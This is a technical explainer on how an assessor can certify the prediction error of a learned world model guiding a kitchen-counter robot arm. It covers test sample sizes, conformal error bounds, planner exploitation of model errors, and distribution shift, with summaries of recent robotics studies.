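The 59-object test often fails good models. If 99% of objects would pass, the model still has a 45% chance of failing the test, which allows no failures. The assessor can instead test 93 objects and allow one failure, which supports the same claim and lowers the chance of failing the test to 24%. As with trials, the assessor has to choose the plan before seeing any results.

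Testing 59 novel objects at 50 trials each takes 2,950 trials, almost as many as the 3,000 for familiar objects. Even if all 59 pass, 1 novel object in 20 could still fail. If the model is wrong about those objects every time, it misses on 5% of its predictions overall, which is 50 times the rate claimed for the arm.

Testing more objects with fewer trials each gives a tighter bound for the same number of trials. If 299 objects pass ten trials each, the overall miss rate is at most 1%, however strongly trials on the same object are correlated. If 3,000 objects pass one trial each, the bound falls to 0.1%. However, the developer must obtain many more objects, and one trial per object gives little information about which objects the model handles badly. For most developers, it is more realistic to certify a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 for a list of familiar objects and make a separate, weaker claim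 about novel ones.

### What existing tests have found

Comparing predictions on familiar and novel objects is an established practice. *Unsupervised Learning for Physical Interaction through Video Prediction* (Finn, Goodfellow and Levine, 2016) trained models to predict camera images from a robot's actions, using recordings of ten robot arms pushing hundreds of objects in bins. It used two test sets of 1,250 motions each, one with objects from training and one with new objects.

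Some of their models predicted how the pixels of the previous image would move, while others drew each new image from scratch. The models that moved pixels predicted better, and by a larger margin on novel objects. This makes sense, because they don't need to have learned what a new object looks like. The result is good evidence of transfer to new appearances, but the scores compared whole images of 64 by 64 pixels and so gave no error in millimetres. There were also far fewer objects than motions. The novel set used two groups of objects, and if each group filled one bin of 10 to 20, there were at most 40.

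Yin and colleagues ran a similar test with PlayWorld, gradually adding objects to the training data and measuring image error (LPIPS) on held-out fruit and blocks.

| Share of training objects included | LPIPS, held-out fruit | LPIPS, held-out blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0991 | 0.0978 |
| 33% | 0.0794 | 0.0713 |
| 66% | 0.0761 | 0.0684 |
| 100% | 0.0705 | 0.0640 |

The error fell by 29% for fruit and 35% for blocks, with most of the improvement coming from the first third of the objects. Yin and colleagues attribute this to patterns of contact, slipping and deformation that recur across objects. That is plausible, but if adding objects also added hours of data, some of the gain may come from the amount of data alone. The result gives developers a good reason to put many different objects in the play area, but for assessors it has the same limitation as the other image scores. Mistakes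 with fruit and blocks are also fairly harmless, since these objects have no liquid to spill and no handle that could hit someone.

Lee and colleagues measured errors in position and rotation, which is closer to what a certificate needs. They trained a model of pushing on 238 simulated objects, with 2,000 pushes each, and tested it on five simulated and five physical objects not in the training set. They recorded 600 pushes of each physical object, using up to 400 to adapt the model and keeping 200 to measure its error. Their training method, which prepares the model to adapt from a few examples, gave lower errors after the first few pushes than ordinary training on the same simulated data.

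In a separate comparison, the model followed its planned path more accurately than models trained on the test object itself for three of four objects. So a new object need not be much harder to predict, at least for flat pushing with a model that can adapt as it goes. The real robot also moved all four of its test objects to their goals in every trial. But it could take up to 30 pushes and replan after each one, so a large error on a single push would not necessarily have caused a failure, though it would matter near a person's hand.

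Five physical objects provide very little evidence about a population. Even if the model had met an error limit on all 1,000 evaluation pushes, the result would support only the claim that at least 55% of objects would pass, and only if the five were drawn at random. Larger random samples would show how well predictions transfer to other objects from the same range, on the same counter and under the same conditions. Predictions for a different room, a different task or a person reaching in would still need separate evidence.

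### Rare and dangerous objects

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare hazards. If 1 object in 200 is a glass jug of hot liquid, a random draw of 59 objects has a 74% chance of containing no such jug. The arm could pass the test without anyone learning how it handles the object most likely to hurt someone.

The assessor therefore needs a second set of objects, chosen for the harm a wrong prediction could cause. For a kitchen, it might include a full kettle, a pan of oil, a tall glass bottle and a knife. The assessor can find further candidates in the physical records, such as an object with unusually low friction or a balance point far from its centre. Most trials can use safer substitutes, such as cold water in the kettle or a blunt knife of the same weight and shape.

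The results from this set should stay separate from those of the random sample. If ten hand-picked kettles were added to the 59 random objects, the combined figure would no longer describe the shop's range or any other population. Each hazardous object needs enough trials to support a claim about that object, such as 300 trials without a miss to support a miss rate of at most 1%.

A claim about kettles in general would need a separate random sample of 59 different kettles for the 95% level. Most developers would probably find it cheaper to add one particular kettle to the list of familiar objects, or to exclude kettles altogether. Excluding them works only if the arm can recognise a kettle it has never seen and leave it alone, so the assessor has to test that too.

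## Turning measured errors into an error bound

The tests on familiar and novel objects count how often the model's error exceeds a limit that the developer fixed in advance. The developer also needs to calculate, from the measured errors, how much margin the planner should leave around a prediction. Conformal prediction provides this margin, with a stated probability that the next error will stay within it. It works with any world model because it uses only the sizes of the errors.

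### Split conformal prediction step by step

The most common version, split conformal prediction, starts with a calibration set of real data that played no part in training. It has four steps:

1. Choose an error score, such as the distance in millimetres between an object's predicted and real positions.
2. Compute the score for each of the n cases in the calibration set.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉. Here δ is the permitted failure rate, and the brackets mean rounding up.
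4. Use that score as the bound for new predictions.

Suppose the errors on 19 calibration pushes, in millimetres, are 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 17, 18, 20, 22, 25, 29, 36 and 61. For a failure rate of 10%, the bound is the 18th smallest error, 36 mm, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18.

This works because, if the next push is exchangeable with the other 19, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 errors are ranked by size. In 18 of those places it is no larger than 36 mm, so the statistical coverage is at least 90%. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

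The formula needs enough data to give a finite bound. With only eight pushes, it would use the ninth smallest of eight errors, which does not exist. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), a navigation method for a robot that balances on a ball, gives the condition for a finite bound as δ ≥ 1/(n + 1).

### Applying it to the kitchen-counter arm

The arm's permitted failure rate is 0.001 per 20-step rollout. One approach is to bound each step separately, with a failure rate of at most 0.001/20, or 0.00005. The chance of a failure anywhere in the rollout is then at most 0.001, however the errors at different steps are related. But certifying a rate that low requires at least 19,999 calibration transitions, each a single 0.1-second step.

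The other approach gives each rollout one score, its worst error at any step, and needs at least 999 rollouts. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) uses this kind of score for errors in estimating a system's state. Errors within a rollout can depend on each other in any way, because each rollout counts only once. But the calibration rollouts have to come from the same closed-loop process as future ones, with the same controller reacting to the same kind of observations.

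Both minimums amount to about 33 minutes of motion, but the whole-rollout score is still the better choice for the arm. Transitions from the same push are not independent, so 19,999 of them are equivalent to far fewer independent samples. A bound on one-step errors is also of little use for bounding the position error after 2 seconds until someone works out how the errors build up. The whole-rollout score doesn't need this step because it is the worst error in a rollout, which is the quantity that the certificate limits.

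With 999 rollouts, the bound is the largest error, so a single faulty tracker reading could set it. With 1,999 rollouts, the bound is the second-largest error.

The failure rate of 0.001 is also an average over possible calibration sets. If the assessor repeated the procedure many times with 999 new rollouts each time, the resulting bounds would fail 1 time in 1,000 on average, but about 37% of them would fail more often. The arm's certificate requires 95% confidence in its failure rate, which the assessor can achieve by using the largest error from about 3,000 independent rollouts as the bound. This is the same number of rollouts as in the test with no misses.

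### Choosing what counts as one case

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Episode-Calibrated Action Prefixes from Robot-Object Graph Forecasts* how much the unit of calibration matters. They used conformal bounds with a target of 90% coverage to decide how many of eight planned commands a robot should carry out before observing the scene again. Their data were 206 recorded episodes in which a human-operated pusher moved a simulated T-shaped block.

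With short windows pooled from all the calibration episodes, the error exceeded the tolerance at least once in 29 of 60 test episodes. Scoring each whole episode by its worst error reduced this to 4 of 60, but the rule became more cautious and approved an average of 4.0 commands at a time instead of 6.9. Recordings of a real rectangular object gave a similar result at a tolerance of 2 mm, with 22 violations for pooled windows and 5 for whole episodes. At 1 mm, the whole-episode rule never approved a command.

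The pooled bound failed because an episode contains many windows. Even if each window has 90% coverage, ten independent windows have a 65% chance of at least one miss. The kitchen arm makes 1,800 predictions an hour, so if misses are independent, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 gives about an 83% chance of at least one miss per hour. Supporting a claim that 999 hours in 1,000 pass without a miss would require at least 999 hours of calibration data, with each hour counting as one case.

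For novel objects, each object again counts as one case. If the assessor scores each randomly drawn object by its worst error over a fixed number of pushes, 19 objects are enough for a bound with 95% coverage on average. To have 95% confidence in that coverage, the assessor needs 59 objects, as in the pass-or-fail test.

### Why the bound can hold overall but fail for one object

The guarantee averages over everything that varies between calibration rollouts, including the objects, speeds and contacts. The overall failure rate can therefore be acceptable even when the rate for one object is much higher, as in the test on ten familiar objects. The same applies to contact. If 2% of predictions involve a collision, the bound could fail for 1 in 20 of those predictions without the overall failure rate exceeding 1 in 1,000.

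In *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, Marques and Berenson (2026) measured this effect with a simulated robot that crossed both normal and slippery floors. They set a 90% coverage target and calculated a single bound for each of four maps. On normal floors, the bound covered every outcome, but the predicted region was 40 to 53 times larger than necessary. On slippery floors, it covered only 62% to 72% of outcomes. An assessor who saw only the overall coverage would have missed this shortfall.

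Marques and Berenson cite a proof that a bound calibrated on a finite set cannot have the stated coverage for each specific push, unless the predicted region is too large to be useful. A practical compromise is to divide the pushes into groups and calibrate each group separately, which statisticians call Mondrian conformal prediction.

Grouping by contact is awkward because nobody knows before a push whether the bottle will slide or topple. *Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces* (Marques, Popov and Berenson, 2026) addresses this with a method called CaPTURe, which builds a separate region for each possible kind of contact, using that group's bound, and then combines the regions. The developer must define the groups without using the data that set the bounds. The coverage guarantee applies to only one step. Marques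 and colleagues tested the method in simulation, on a marble maze and a peg-insertion task.

Each group also needs its own calibration data. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, separate bounds for the arm's ten familiar objects would require at least 999 rollouts per object, or 9,990 in total. The arm's play data contain only six topples in 30 hours, so collecting 999 at that rate would take about 5,000 hours. The assessor could stage topples instead, but the bound would then apply only to topples that resemble the staged ones.

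### SLS², a planner that uses the bound

To prevent accidents, the planner has to allow for the error bound when it chooses actions. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, present a method for this called SLS², which plans from camera images using a latent world model. The latent state s contains the encoded image and its recent changes. The model f predicts the next state from s and an action u, and the one-step error e is the difference between the real next state and that prediction. Its score is:

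r = eᵀΣ⁻¹e

The matrix Σ describes the typical size and direction of the model's errors, so an error counts for less in directions where the model is usually imprecise. Nath and colleagues use half of the calibration data to estimate Σ and the other half to find the ranked score q. The errors with r ≤ q form an ellipsoid. For a plan of T steps with a total failure rate of δ, they calibrate each step at δ/T, as in the step-by-step approach described for the kitchen arm.

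A second ellipsoid, the in-domain region, encloses 90% of the calibration states. The planner has to stay inside this region because there is little evidence about the size of the errors outside it.

To find out where errors could lead, SLS² uses system level synthesis, a control method that plans the robot's actions together with the corrections it will make if it drifts off course. Near the planned path, it replaces the learned model with a linear approximation:

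Δsₖ₊₁ = AₖΔsₖ + BₖΔuₖ + Eₖwₖ

Here Δs is the deviation from the planned state, Δu is the correction to the planned action, and Eₖwₖ can be any error inside the ellipsoid. The matrices A and B describe how deviations and corrections carry over to the next step. Adding up the effects of all possible errors gives a tube around the plan. Because the corrections counteract earlier errors, the tube can grow more slowly than the error bound for an uncorrected rollout. The planner searches for a plan whose whole tube stays inside the in-domain region and avoids the states that a separately calibrated classifier identifies as forbidden.

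### What the SLS² theorem guarantees

Under the theorem, the real latent state and the robot's actions stay inside their tubes at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. In the proof, each of the T errors leaves its ellipsoid with probability at most δ/T. These probabilities add up to at most δ, so the chance that any error leaves its ellipsoid is at most δ.

The main condition is that each error score during use is exchangeable with the calibration scores. The ellipsoids used in planning must also contain the ellipsoids for the states the robot actually reaches, and the controller must handle every permitted error in the linear model. A linear model is a poor approximation when a bottle is pushed near the height where it starts to topple instead of slide. Staying inside the tube does not guarantee safety, because the classifier can miss a forbidden state.

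Nath and colleagues describe their calibration data as held out, but also report building them from the same expert rollouts they used to train the models. Even if they held out individual transitions, information could leak between the training and calibration sets, as with a random split of play data. The calibration errors would then be unusually small and the bound too tight.

### Results for SLS²

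Nath and colleagues tested SLS² on three simulated tasks with safety constraints. In the cube task, an arm had to move a cube while keeping its gripper below 9 cm. In the rope task, two arms had to move a rope without touching an obstacle. In the Reacher task, a two-jointed arm had to avoid a range of joint angles. The table shows the share of trials that stayed safe.

| Task | SLS² | Same constraints, without tubes | No safety constraints |
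|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 94.3% | 30.6% | 0% |
| Rope | 100% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| Reacher | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Allowing for model error clearly helped with the cube and the rope. Nath and colleagues report 35 trials per task, so the cube result means 33 safe trials and two failures. (The 30.6% matches 11 of 36 trials, so the comparison may have included one more trial.) The true failure rate for the cube could still be as high as about 17% at 95% confidence. The rope result, with no failures in 35 trials, supports only a failure rate below about 8% at the same confidence.

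The calibration also permitted failure rates of 10% for the cube and Reacher and 40% for the rope, which are 100 and 400 times the kitchen arm's rate. For the cube and rope, Σ was the same in every state, so the ellipsoid was no larger in difficult situations than in easy ones. Planning took about 0.36 seconds per step for the cube, while the kitchen arm's steps last 0.1 seconds.

Two real arms manipulated a rope using the basic planner, without tubes or safety constraints. This shows that the world model can guide real arms but does not test the safety guarantee. The study also tested its pushing task, Push-T, only without safety constraints, and the planner succeeded 52% of the time.

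### How a planner breaks exchangeability

A bound calibrated on random pushes may not hold for the pushes the planner chooses, because the planner favours pushes for which the model predicts better outcomes than actually occur. The chosen pushes are not exchangeable with the calibration pushes, and their errors are more likely to be among the largest. Adding more random pushes to the calibration set doesn't solve this.

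Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found that searching longer can make plans worse. One of their planners samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, samples new ones similar to those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. In a simulated navigation task, its success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, even though the predicted results kept improving. In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner they tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

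Simple safeguards did not reliably catch these plans. Limiting actions to the range in the training data cut the share of lost problems from 52% to 37% in the navigation task, but left it at 16% in a cube-moving task. Measures of novelty in the predicted states did little better than chance at separating failed plans from successful ones. In the cube task, 95% of the failed plans had predicted end states as close to the training data as real images were. SLS² also uses its in-domain region to check whether predicted states look familiar, so it could miss such plans, although it uses a different planner.

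Tian and colleagues had more success checking whether a plan's actions agree with its predicted states. They trained a small network to infer the robot's total movement from two consecutive states, and penalised plans whose actions did not match that movement. Success in the navigation task rose from 39% to 76%, and planning took only 0.2% longer. In *Back on Track* (2026), the planner samples actions close to those of an existing policy, so it exploits model errors less, though it still can. Both methods help reduce errors, but neither restores the conformal guarantee.

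For the error bound to hold, the assessor has to calibrate on actions that the planner chose, with the model, search settings and safety margin all frozen. The margin has to be frozen because widening it rules out some pushes and so changes what the planner chooses. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates and Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the same problem for robots whose actions influence their surroundings. New control inputs change the distribution of outcomes, so the earlier calibration data no longer represent that distribution.

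Li and colleagues recalibrated the bound in a running simulator, using trials of the policy in use. The number of episodes that exceeded the tolerance fell from 15 to 2 out of 60, but the robot had to request new commands almost twice as often. They conclude that every new rule for executing actions needs its own closed-loop check.

Exchangeability can also fail even when the planner stays the same. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that wear, sensor drift and changing surroundings shift the distribution of a robot's data, so the guarantee does not strictly hold in long-term use. Reweighting the calibration data or updating the bound during operation can help, but both require further assumptions.

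### Calibrating a policy, a situation or a planning problem

Other methods calibrate something different and therefore support different claims. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, calibrate rollouts of one fixed policy. For a given starting state, conformal prediction gives a region of possible states at each step, and the start passes if none of these regions touches an unsafe state. If a share x of N random starts pass, the theorem gives this lower limit on the probability of staying safe:

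(x − √(ln(2/ε)/2N))(1 − α)(1 − ε)

Here α is the failure rate permitted for the regions, and ε allows for an unrepresentative sample of starts. Ma and colleagues used 1,000 calibration trajectories and 2,000 starts, with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, which limits the result to 83% even if every start passes. The theorem also assumes that the regions have their stated coverage from every individual start, whereas split conformal prediction guarantees it only on average. An assessor could avoid this assumption by subtracting α instead of multiplying by 1 − α, which lowers the limit only slightly when nearly all the starts pass.

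This approach suits a robot whose policy no longer changes, because the calibration data can come from the behaviour in use. Retraining the policy would require new calibration data. The experiments simulated driving, flying, balancing and similar control tasks, but not object handling.

Marques and Berenson instead set a separate error bound for each kind of situation. Their method, OCULAR, uses camera images, speed and the chosen action to group cases with similar errors. On slippery floors in maps that were not in the calibration data, the bounds contained 91% to 94% of outcomes, compared with a target of 90%. A kitchen arm could use the same idea to leave more room on a wet counter it has never seen. But images alone may put a full jug and an empty one in the same group. The guarantee also covers only one step, and the tests were simulated.

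*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) calibrates over whole planning problems, each with its own obstacles, start and goal. The score for a problem is the largest distance between the predicted and real paths across all the plans that solve it according to the model. The planner then enlarges every obstacle and shrinks the goal by the resulting bound.

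In principle this deals with exploitation, because the bound already allows for the worst plan the planner could choose. In practice, Natraj and colleagues ran only ten plans for each of 100 calibration problems, and a planner that searches thousands of candidates could find one with a larger error. At the 90% setting, all plans for a simulated quadrotor succeeded, compared with about 55% without the margin. The guarantee is an average over problems, so it could fail repeatedly for one awkward kitchen layout. At the kitchen arm's failure rate, the method would need at least 999 calibration problems, which would take about 167 hours with ten plans each and a minute per trial.

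| Method | What it calibrates | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Nath and colleagues | One-step errors in the latent state | The latent state stays inside the planned tube for T steps |
| Ma and colleagues | Rollouts of one fixed policy | This policy stays safe for a set number of steps from a random start |
| Marques and Berenson | One-step errors, grouped by situation | The next state falls inside the predicted region at the stated rate in each group |
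| Natraj and colleagues | The worst path error in each planning problem | A plan made with the added margin succeeds on a random new problem at the stated rate |

The kitchen arm's certificate instead covers an object's position in millimetres over 2 seconds, so the simple whole-rollout bound fits it best. The 3,000 planner-chosen trials with familiar objects can also serve as the calibration set if the assessor recorded the worst error in each. If the largest of these errors is 46 mm, the developer can keep the 50 mm margin, but if it is 64 mm, the developer has to improve the model or widen the margin. Either change affects which pushes the planner chooses, so the assessor needs another 3,000 trials.

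## Judging how far test results carry to unseen situations

An error bound from 3,000 calibration rollouts holds for future rollouts under the same conditions. Conditions in a kitchen change when the counter gets wet, someone swaps the light bulbs, or someone reaches for the cup that the arm is pushing. Statisticians call such a difference between the data and the conditions of use a distribution shift. Tests under the old conditions cannot show how large the errors will be after a shift unless the assessor also assumes something about how the old and new conditions are related.

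### Two models with the same test record

Suppose a developer trains two world models, A and B, that make identical predictions in all 3,000 trials and always stay within the 50 mm limit. Then someone rests a hand on the counter, 100 mm in front of a sliding cup. Model A predicts that the cup will stop against the fingers, while model B predicts that it will slide 200 mm, as it would on an empty counter.

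Suppose two models differ only in what they predict when a hand is present. At most one of them is right, but no trial contained a hand, so their test records are the same. Any rule that judges models by their test records alone must approve both or reject both. Running 30,000 trials instead of 3,000 wouldn't help, because those trials would contain no hands either.

Without a further assumption, the assessor has to allow for the worst case. If a hand is present in 1 prediction out of 20, the model might miss in all of those predictions. The overall miss rate could then be as high as 0.95 × 0.1% + 5%, or about 5.1%, which is 51 times the 0.1% claimed for the arm. Several kinds of assumption give a lower figure, but each needs different data and can fail in a different way.

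### Reweighting the calibration data

Sometimes the new conditions contain the same situations as the old ones in different proportions. Weighted conformal prediction, an extension of the method used to set the error bound, corrects for this by giving each calibration case a weight:

w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

Here x is everything known before the outcome, including the planned action, p(x) is how often x occurs in the calibration data, and q(x) is how often it occurs in use. For a permitted failure rate δ, the bound is the smallest error r that satisfies:

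total weight of calibration cases with error ≤ r ≥ (1 − δ) × (total weight of all calibration cases + weight of the new case)

If every weight is 1, this is ordinary conformal prediction.

The 19 calibration pushes used earlier gave a bound of 36 mm at a 10% failure rate. Suppose the four pushes with the largest errors (25, 29, 36 and 61 mm) were fast and the rest were slow, and that fast pushes make up 20% of pushes under the calibration conditions but 40% in use. Each fast push then has a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2, and each slow one 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. With a new slow push included, the weights add up to 20, so the calibration pushes within the bound must have a total weight of at least 18. Those with errors up to 36 mm total only 17.25, so the bound rises to 61 mm. It is also 61 mm for a new fast push.

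Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, apply this to a robot whose policy changes while its world model stays the same. The weight is then a product of two ratios:

w(s, a) = [d_use(s)/d_cal(s)] × [π_use(a|s)/π_cal(a|s)]

The d ratio compares how often the robot is in state s, and the π ratio compares how often it chooses action a in that state. If the ratios are unknown, a classifier can estimate them by learning to tell calibration cases from cases in use. It needs observations and actions from the new conditions but no measured outcomes, so the kitchen arm's ordinary logs would be enough.

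Mittal and Gupta tested the method on 192 one-step transitions recorded with a real robot arm. They resampled these so that the calibration set contained mostly small movements and the test set mostly large ones. Under the strongest shift, ordinary bounds with a 90% target covered 55.0% of outcomes, while bounds with learned weights covered 90.9%. This confirms the theory for a shift the researchers designed, but a real change, such as moving the robot to a different kitchen, would be less orderly.

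The weighting correction reduces the information in the calibration data. Under the strongest shift, 500 weighted cases carried about as much information as 73 unweighted ones. At that ratio, the kitchen arm would need about 20,500 weighted rollouts to match 3,000 unweighted ones. Capping the weights at 5 raised the equivalent number from 73 to 125, but coverage fell to 83.8%.

Errors in the weights also weaken the guarantee. Coverage can fall short of its target by as much as the total variation distance between the true and estimated conditions, which is the largest difference in any event's probability under the two. This distance was at most 0.9% in the experiment, which hardly matters when the permitted failure rate is 10%. For the kitchen arm, the same distance would raise the guaranteed maximum failure rate from 0.1% to 1.0%.

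The guarantee also covers only one step. Over a whole rollout, the action ratios multiply, so if each of 20 actions is twice as likely under the new planner, the rollout's weight exceeds one million.

Reweighting fails completely for hands, because p(x) is zero and there are no cases to reweight. It also fails if the same input starts to produce different outcomes. For example, a film of oil that the camera cannot see changes how far a mug slides without changing x, so the weights stay the same while the errors grow.

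### Limiting the size of the shift

Robust conformal prediction doesn't require anyone to know what changed. The assessor assumes only that the distribution of errors has moved by no more than some amount r, and widens the bound to cover the worst case. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, write this as:

C_robust = C + Δ(r)

C is the ordinary bound, and the extra margin Δ depends on how the assessor measures the shift. The assessor can limit an f-divergence, one of a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ, and compute the margin by optimisation. The assessor can instead use the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which is easier to interpret. It allows every error to grow by up to ε, and a share ρ of the errors to become arbitrarily large. The robust bound is then the ordinary bound for a failure rate of δ − ρ, plus ε.

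If the largest error in the kitchen arm's 3,000 rollouts is 46 mm and a knock to the camera can add at most 3 mm to any error, the bound rises to 49 mm and still meets the limit. The share ρ of predictions that can have errors of any size is much harder to accommodate. It has to be smaller than the permitted failure rate of 0.001, and even a ρ of 0.0005 raises the minimum number of rollouts from 999 to 1,999. If hands are present in 5% of predictions and can cause errors of any size, ρ is 0.05 and no finite bound exists.

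The weakness of this approach is that r cannot be estimated from the old data. Somebody has to justify it from measurements or engineering knowledge, as with the 3 mm for the camera. Rahaman and colleagues make the required r smaller by tracking a measurable cause of the shift, such as traffic density. They train a model to generate artificial data for each traffic density, calibrate on the data for the current one, and use the robust margin to cover the difference between artificial and real data. They tested this in simulation. A kitchen arm could do the same with light levels, but not with oil on the counter unless it could measure the oil.

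### Limiting how fast errors grow away from the data

A third approach starts from the idea that a model which is accurate for one push should be nearly as accurate for a very similar push. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, turn this into a bound:

error at a new point ≤ Lₑ × distance to a data point + error at that data point

Lₑ, the Lipschitz constant of the error, is the most the error can change per unit of distance. The trusted domain is the region where the bound stays below a chosen limit.

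Suppose the nearest data point is a push with an error of 10 mm over the full 2 seconds, and a new push differs only in where the gripper touches the object. The table shows the bound on the new push's error for two illustrative values of Lₑ.

| Distance between contact points | Error bound, Lₑ = 0.4 | Error bound, Lₑ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 10 mm | 10 mm |
| 20 mm | 18 mm | 50 mm |
| 40 mm | 26 mm | 90 mm |
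| 100 mm | 50 mm | 210 mm |

With a 50 mm limit, the trusted domain extends 100 mm from the data point if Lₑ is 0.4, but only 20 mm if Lₑ is 2. Real pushes also differ in speed, angle and load, so the assessor has to combine all of these into one distance. Each added property multiplies the number of data points needed.

Lₑ isn't known in advance, so Knuth and colleagues estimate it from many batches of independently sampled pairs. For each pair, they divide the difference in error by the distance between the two samples, and they record the largest ratio in each batch. They then fit a statistical distribution to these maxima and use its estimated upper limit plus a margin. Their full guarantee needs three such constants. With 97.5% confidence in each, the chance that all three estimates are high enough is about 93%, and this figure is exact only for infinitely large batches.

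The method worked well on a simulated seven-jointed arm. The planner stayed inside the trusted domain, where the bound on tracking error was 0.111 in the units of the arm's state. The largest error in 25 runs was 0.038, compared with 1.265 for a planner that ignored the domain. In another test, the arm had to move around a table, and none of the 20 plans led to a collision.

These tests did not involve handling objects, which would fit the method's assumptions less well. Knuth and colleagues assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and their controller needs at least as many control inputs as state variables. A pushed mug adds its position and rotation to the state but adds no control inputs. Contact can also invalidate the error bound, because the error can jump near the push height at which a bottle topples instead of sliding, and no finite Lₑ can account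 for a jump.

The samples for estimating Lₑ also have to come from the domain itself, so the bound covers pushes between the tested ones but cannot extend a model's certificate to a kind of situation that nobody has sampled. For the kitchen arm, the assumptions might apply as follows.

| Change in use | Assumption that might cover it | What the assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| More fast pushes than in calibration | Known weights | Logs from use, and enough fast pushes in the calibration set |
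| A slightly displaced camera | Limited shift | A measured limit on how much displacement adds to the error |
| Contact points between the tested ones | Limited error growth | Independent samples across the area, with no switch from sliding to toppling |
| Oil that the camera cannot see | None | New trials on an oily counter |
| A hand in the workspace | None | New trials with hands |

### What tests under changed conditions have found

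Experiments can show how well models cope with particular changes, even where no theorem applies. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) trained the video generator Veo 2 to produce video that follows a robot's actions. The team used an image editor to alter a picture of the workspace, and the model then predicted 8-second episodes in which a policy chose the actions. The team also rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects and ran the same policies on a two-armed robot. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials.

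The edits added a coloured cloth as a background, a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. For the strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that the toys would reduce success least and the unfamiliar objects most. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, but its 95% interval includes zero because there were so few conditions. The model also compared five policies well under new backgrounds and distractions. New objects gave a weaker test because every policy did badly with them, leaving little difference to predict.

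*SC3-Eval* tested a change of task. Its world model was trained on 381 hours of a robot clearing a table, putting utensils in one bin and rubbish in another. The new task swapped the two bins but kept the same table, objects and kinds of motion. When policies reacted to the predicted images, the correlation between predicted and real success rates fell from 0.984 to 0.870. Ranking errors also grew. For each result, the study identified the other results that the model had ranked on the wrong side of it, and took the largest real gap in success rate. The average of these gaps rose from 2 to 17 percentage points.

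When the model received recorded actions instead, the correlation barely changed (0.959 and 0.962). The weakness appeared only when the policy and model interacted, so a replay test would have missed it. The evidence is limited because *SC3-Eval* used only three policies for the swapped task, all different from the four used for the original. Still, this shift was mild compared with a hand entering the scene.

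Shifts can also affect the direction of errors. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in the WorldGym study *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, compared policies in a physics simulator and in a learned world model. The world model underestimated success for actions from the policy that had produced its training data, and overestimated it for unfamiliar actions. This is a safety problem because the model overestimates success where it has the least evidence. Hallucinated successes may partly explain this.

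The Veo-based model, by contrast, underestimated success under both familiar and changed conditions. An assessor therefore can neither assume that a world model will underestimate success nor correct its predictions by a fixed amount taken from another study.

Adding training data from other sources does not always help. *GigaWorld-1* added recordings from other robots to a model's training data, and the model's score for following the target robot's path fell from 0.257 to 0.148. Adding general videos of physical events left that score almost unchanged at 0.250 and improved the average over all metrics more than the robot recordings did. A developer who adds data to prepare a model for new conditions should test whether the model gets worse under the original conditions.

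### Ranking policies and predicting physical outcomes

Quevedo and colleagues found that their world model ranked the policies correctly even though its estimates of their success rates were wrong. The Veo study found much the same. Like the correlations for familiar objects, a correct ranking helps a developer choose between policies but does little to support a 50 mm error limit.

In *GigaWorld-1*, annotators scored predicted episodes from 0 to 3. An episode with the right outcome scored 3 if the physics was realistic and 2 if objects were distorted or collisions were unrealistic. An episode with the wrong outcome scored 1 if the video was stable and 0 if it was not. An episode that scores 2 is nearly as good for ranking policies as one that scores 3, but near people it could be dangerous, for example if a predicted cup reaches a shelf by passing through someone's finger.

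Automatic checks of contact did not solve this. One metric used a vision-language model to rate contact, friction and force transfer, and its correlation with the human scores was −0.11. A metric for stable backgrounds did worse, at −0.45, because a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly stable background.

Better prediction of the robot's own motion can also be mistaken for better prediction of how objects respond. Newer models receive a picture of where the arm will be at each moment instead of a list of numbers. *Point Dynamics as Proxy for Robotic World Models* (2026) reports that this makes the predicted arm follow its commands far more reliably but improves the response of objects much less. The paper proposes using a simulator to predict how points on the objects will move and a video model to draw the result.

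Longer predictions are a further difficulty. *Most of the Way There* (2026) adapted a general video generator to robot actions. The resulting model ranked first on four of five tracks of the WorldOracle benchmark, but its long predictions were still hard to keep consistent. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that a model that ranks policies well over 20 seconds also predicts positions accurately over the same period.

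### The dispute over verifying a model of the physical world

Some researchers want proofs instead of tests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes building AI systems from three parts: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. Such a proof covers every situation the model allows, including those nobody thought to test. But if the model is wrong about how a robot affects people's hands, the robot can injure someone even though the proof is valid.

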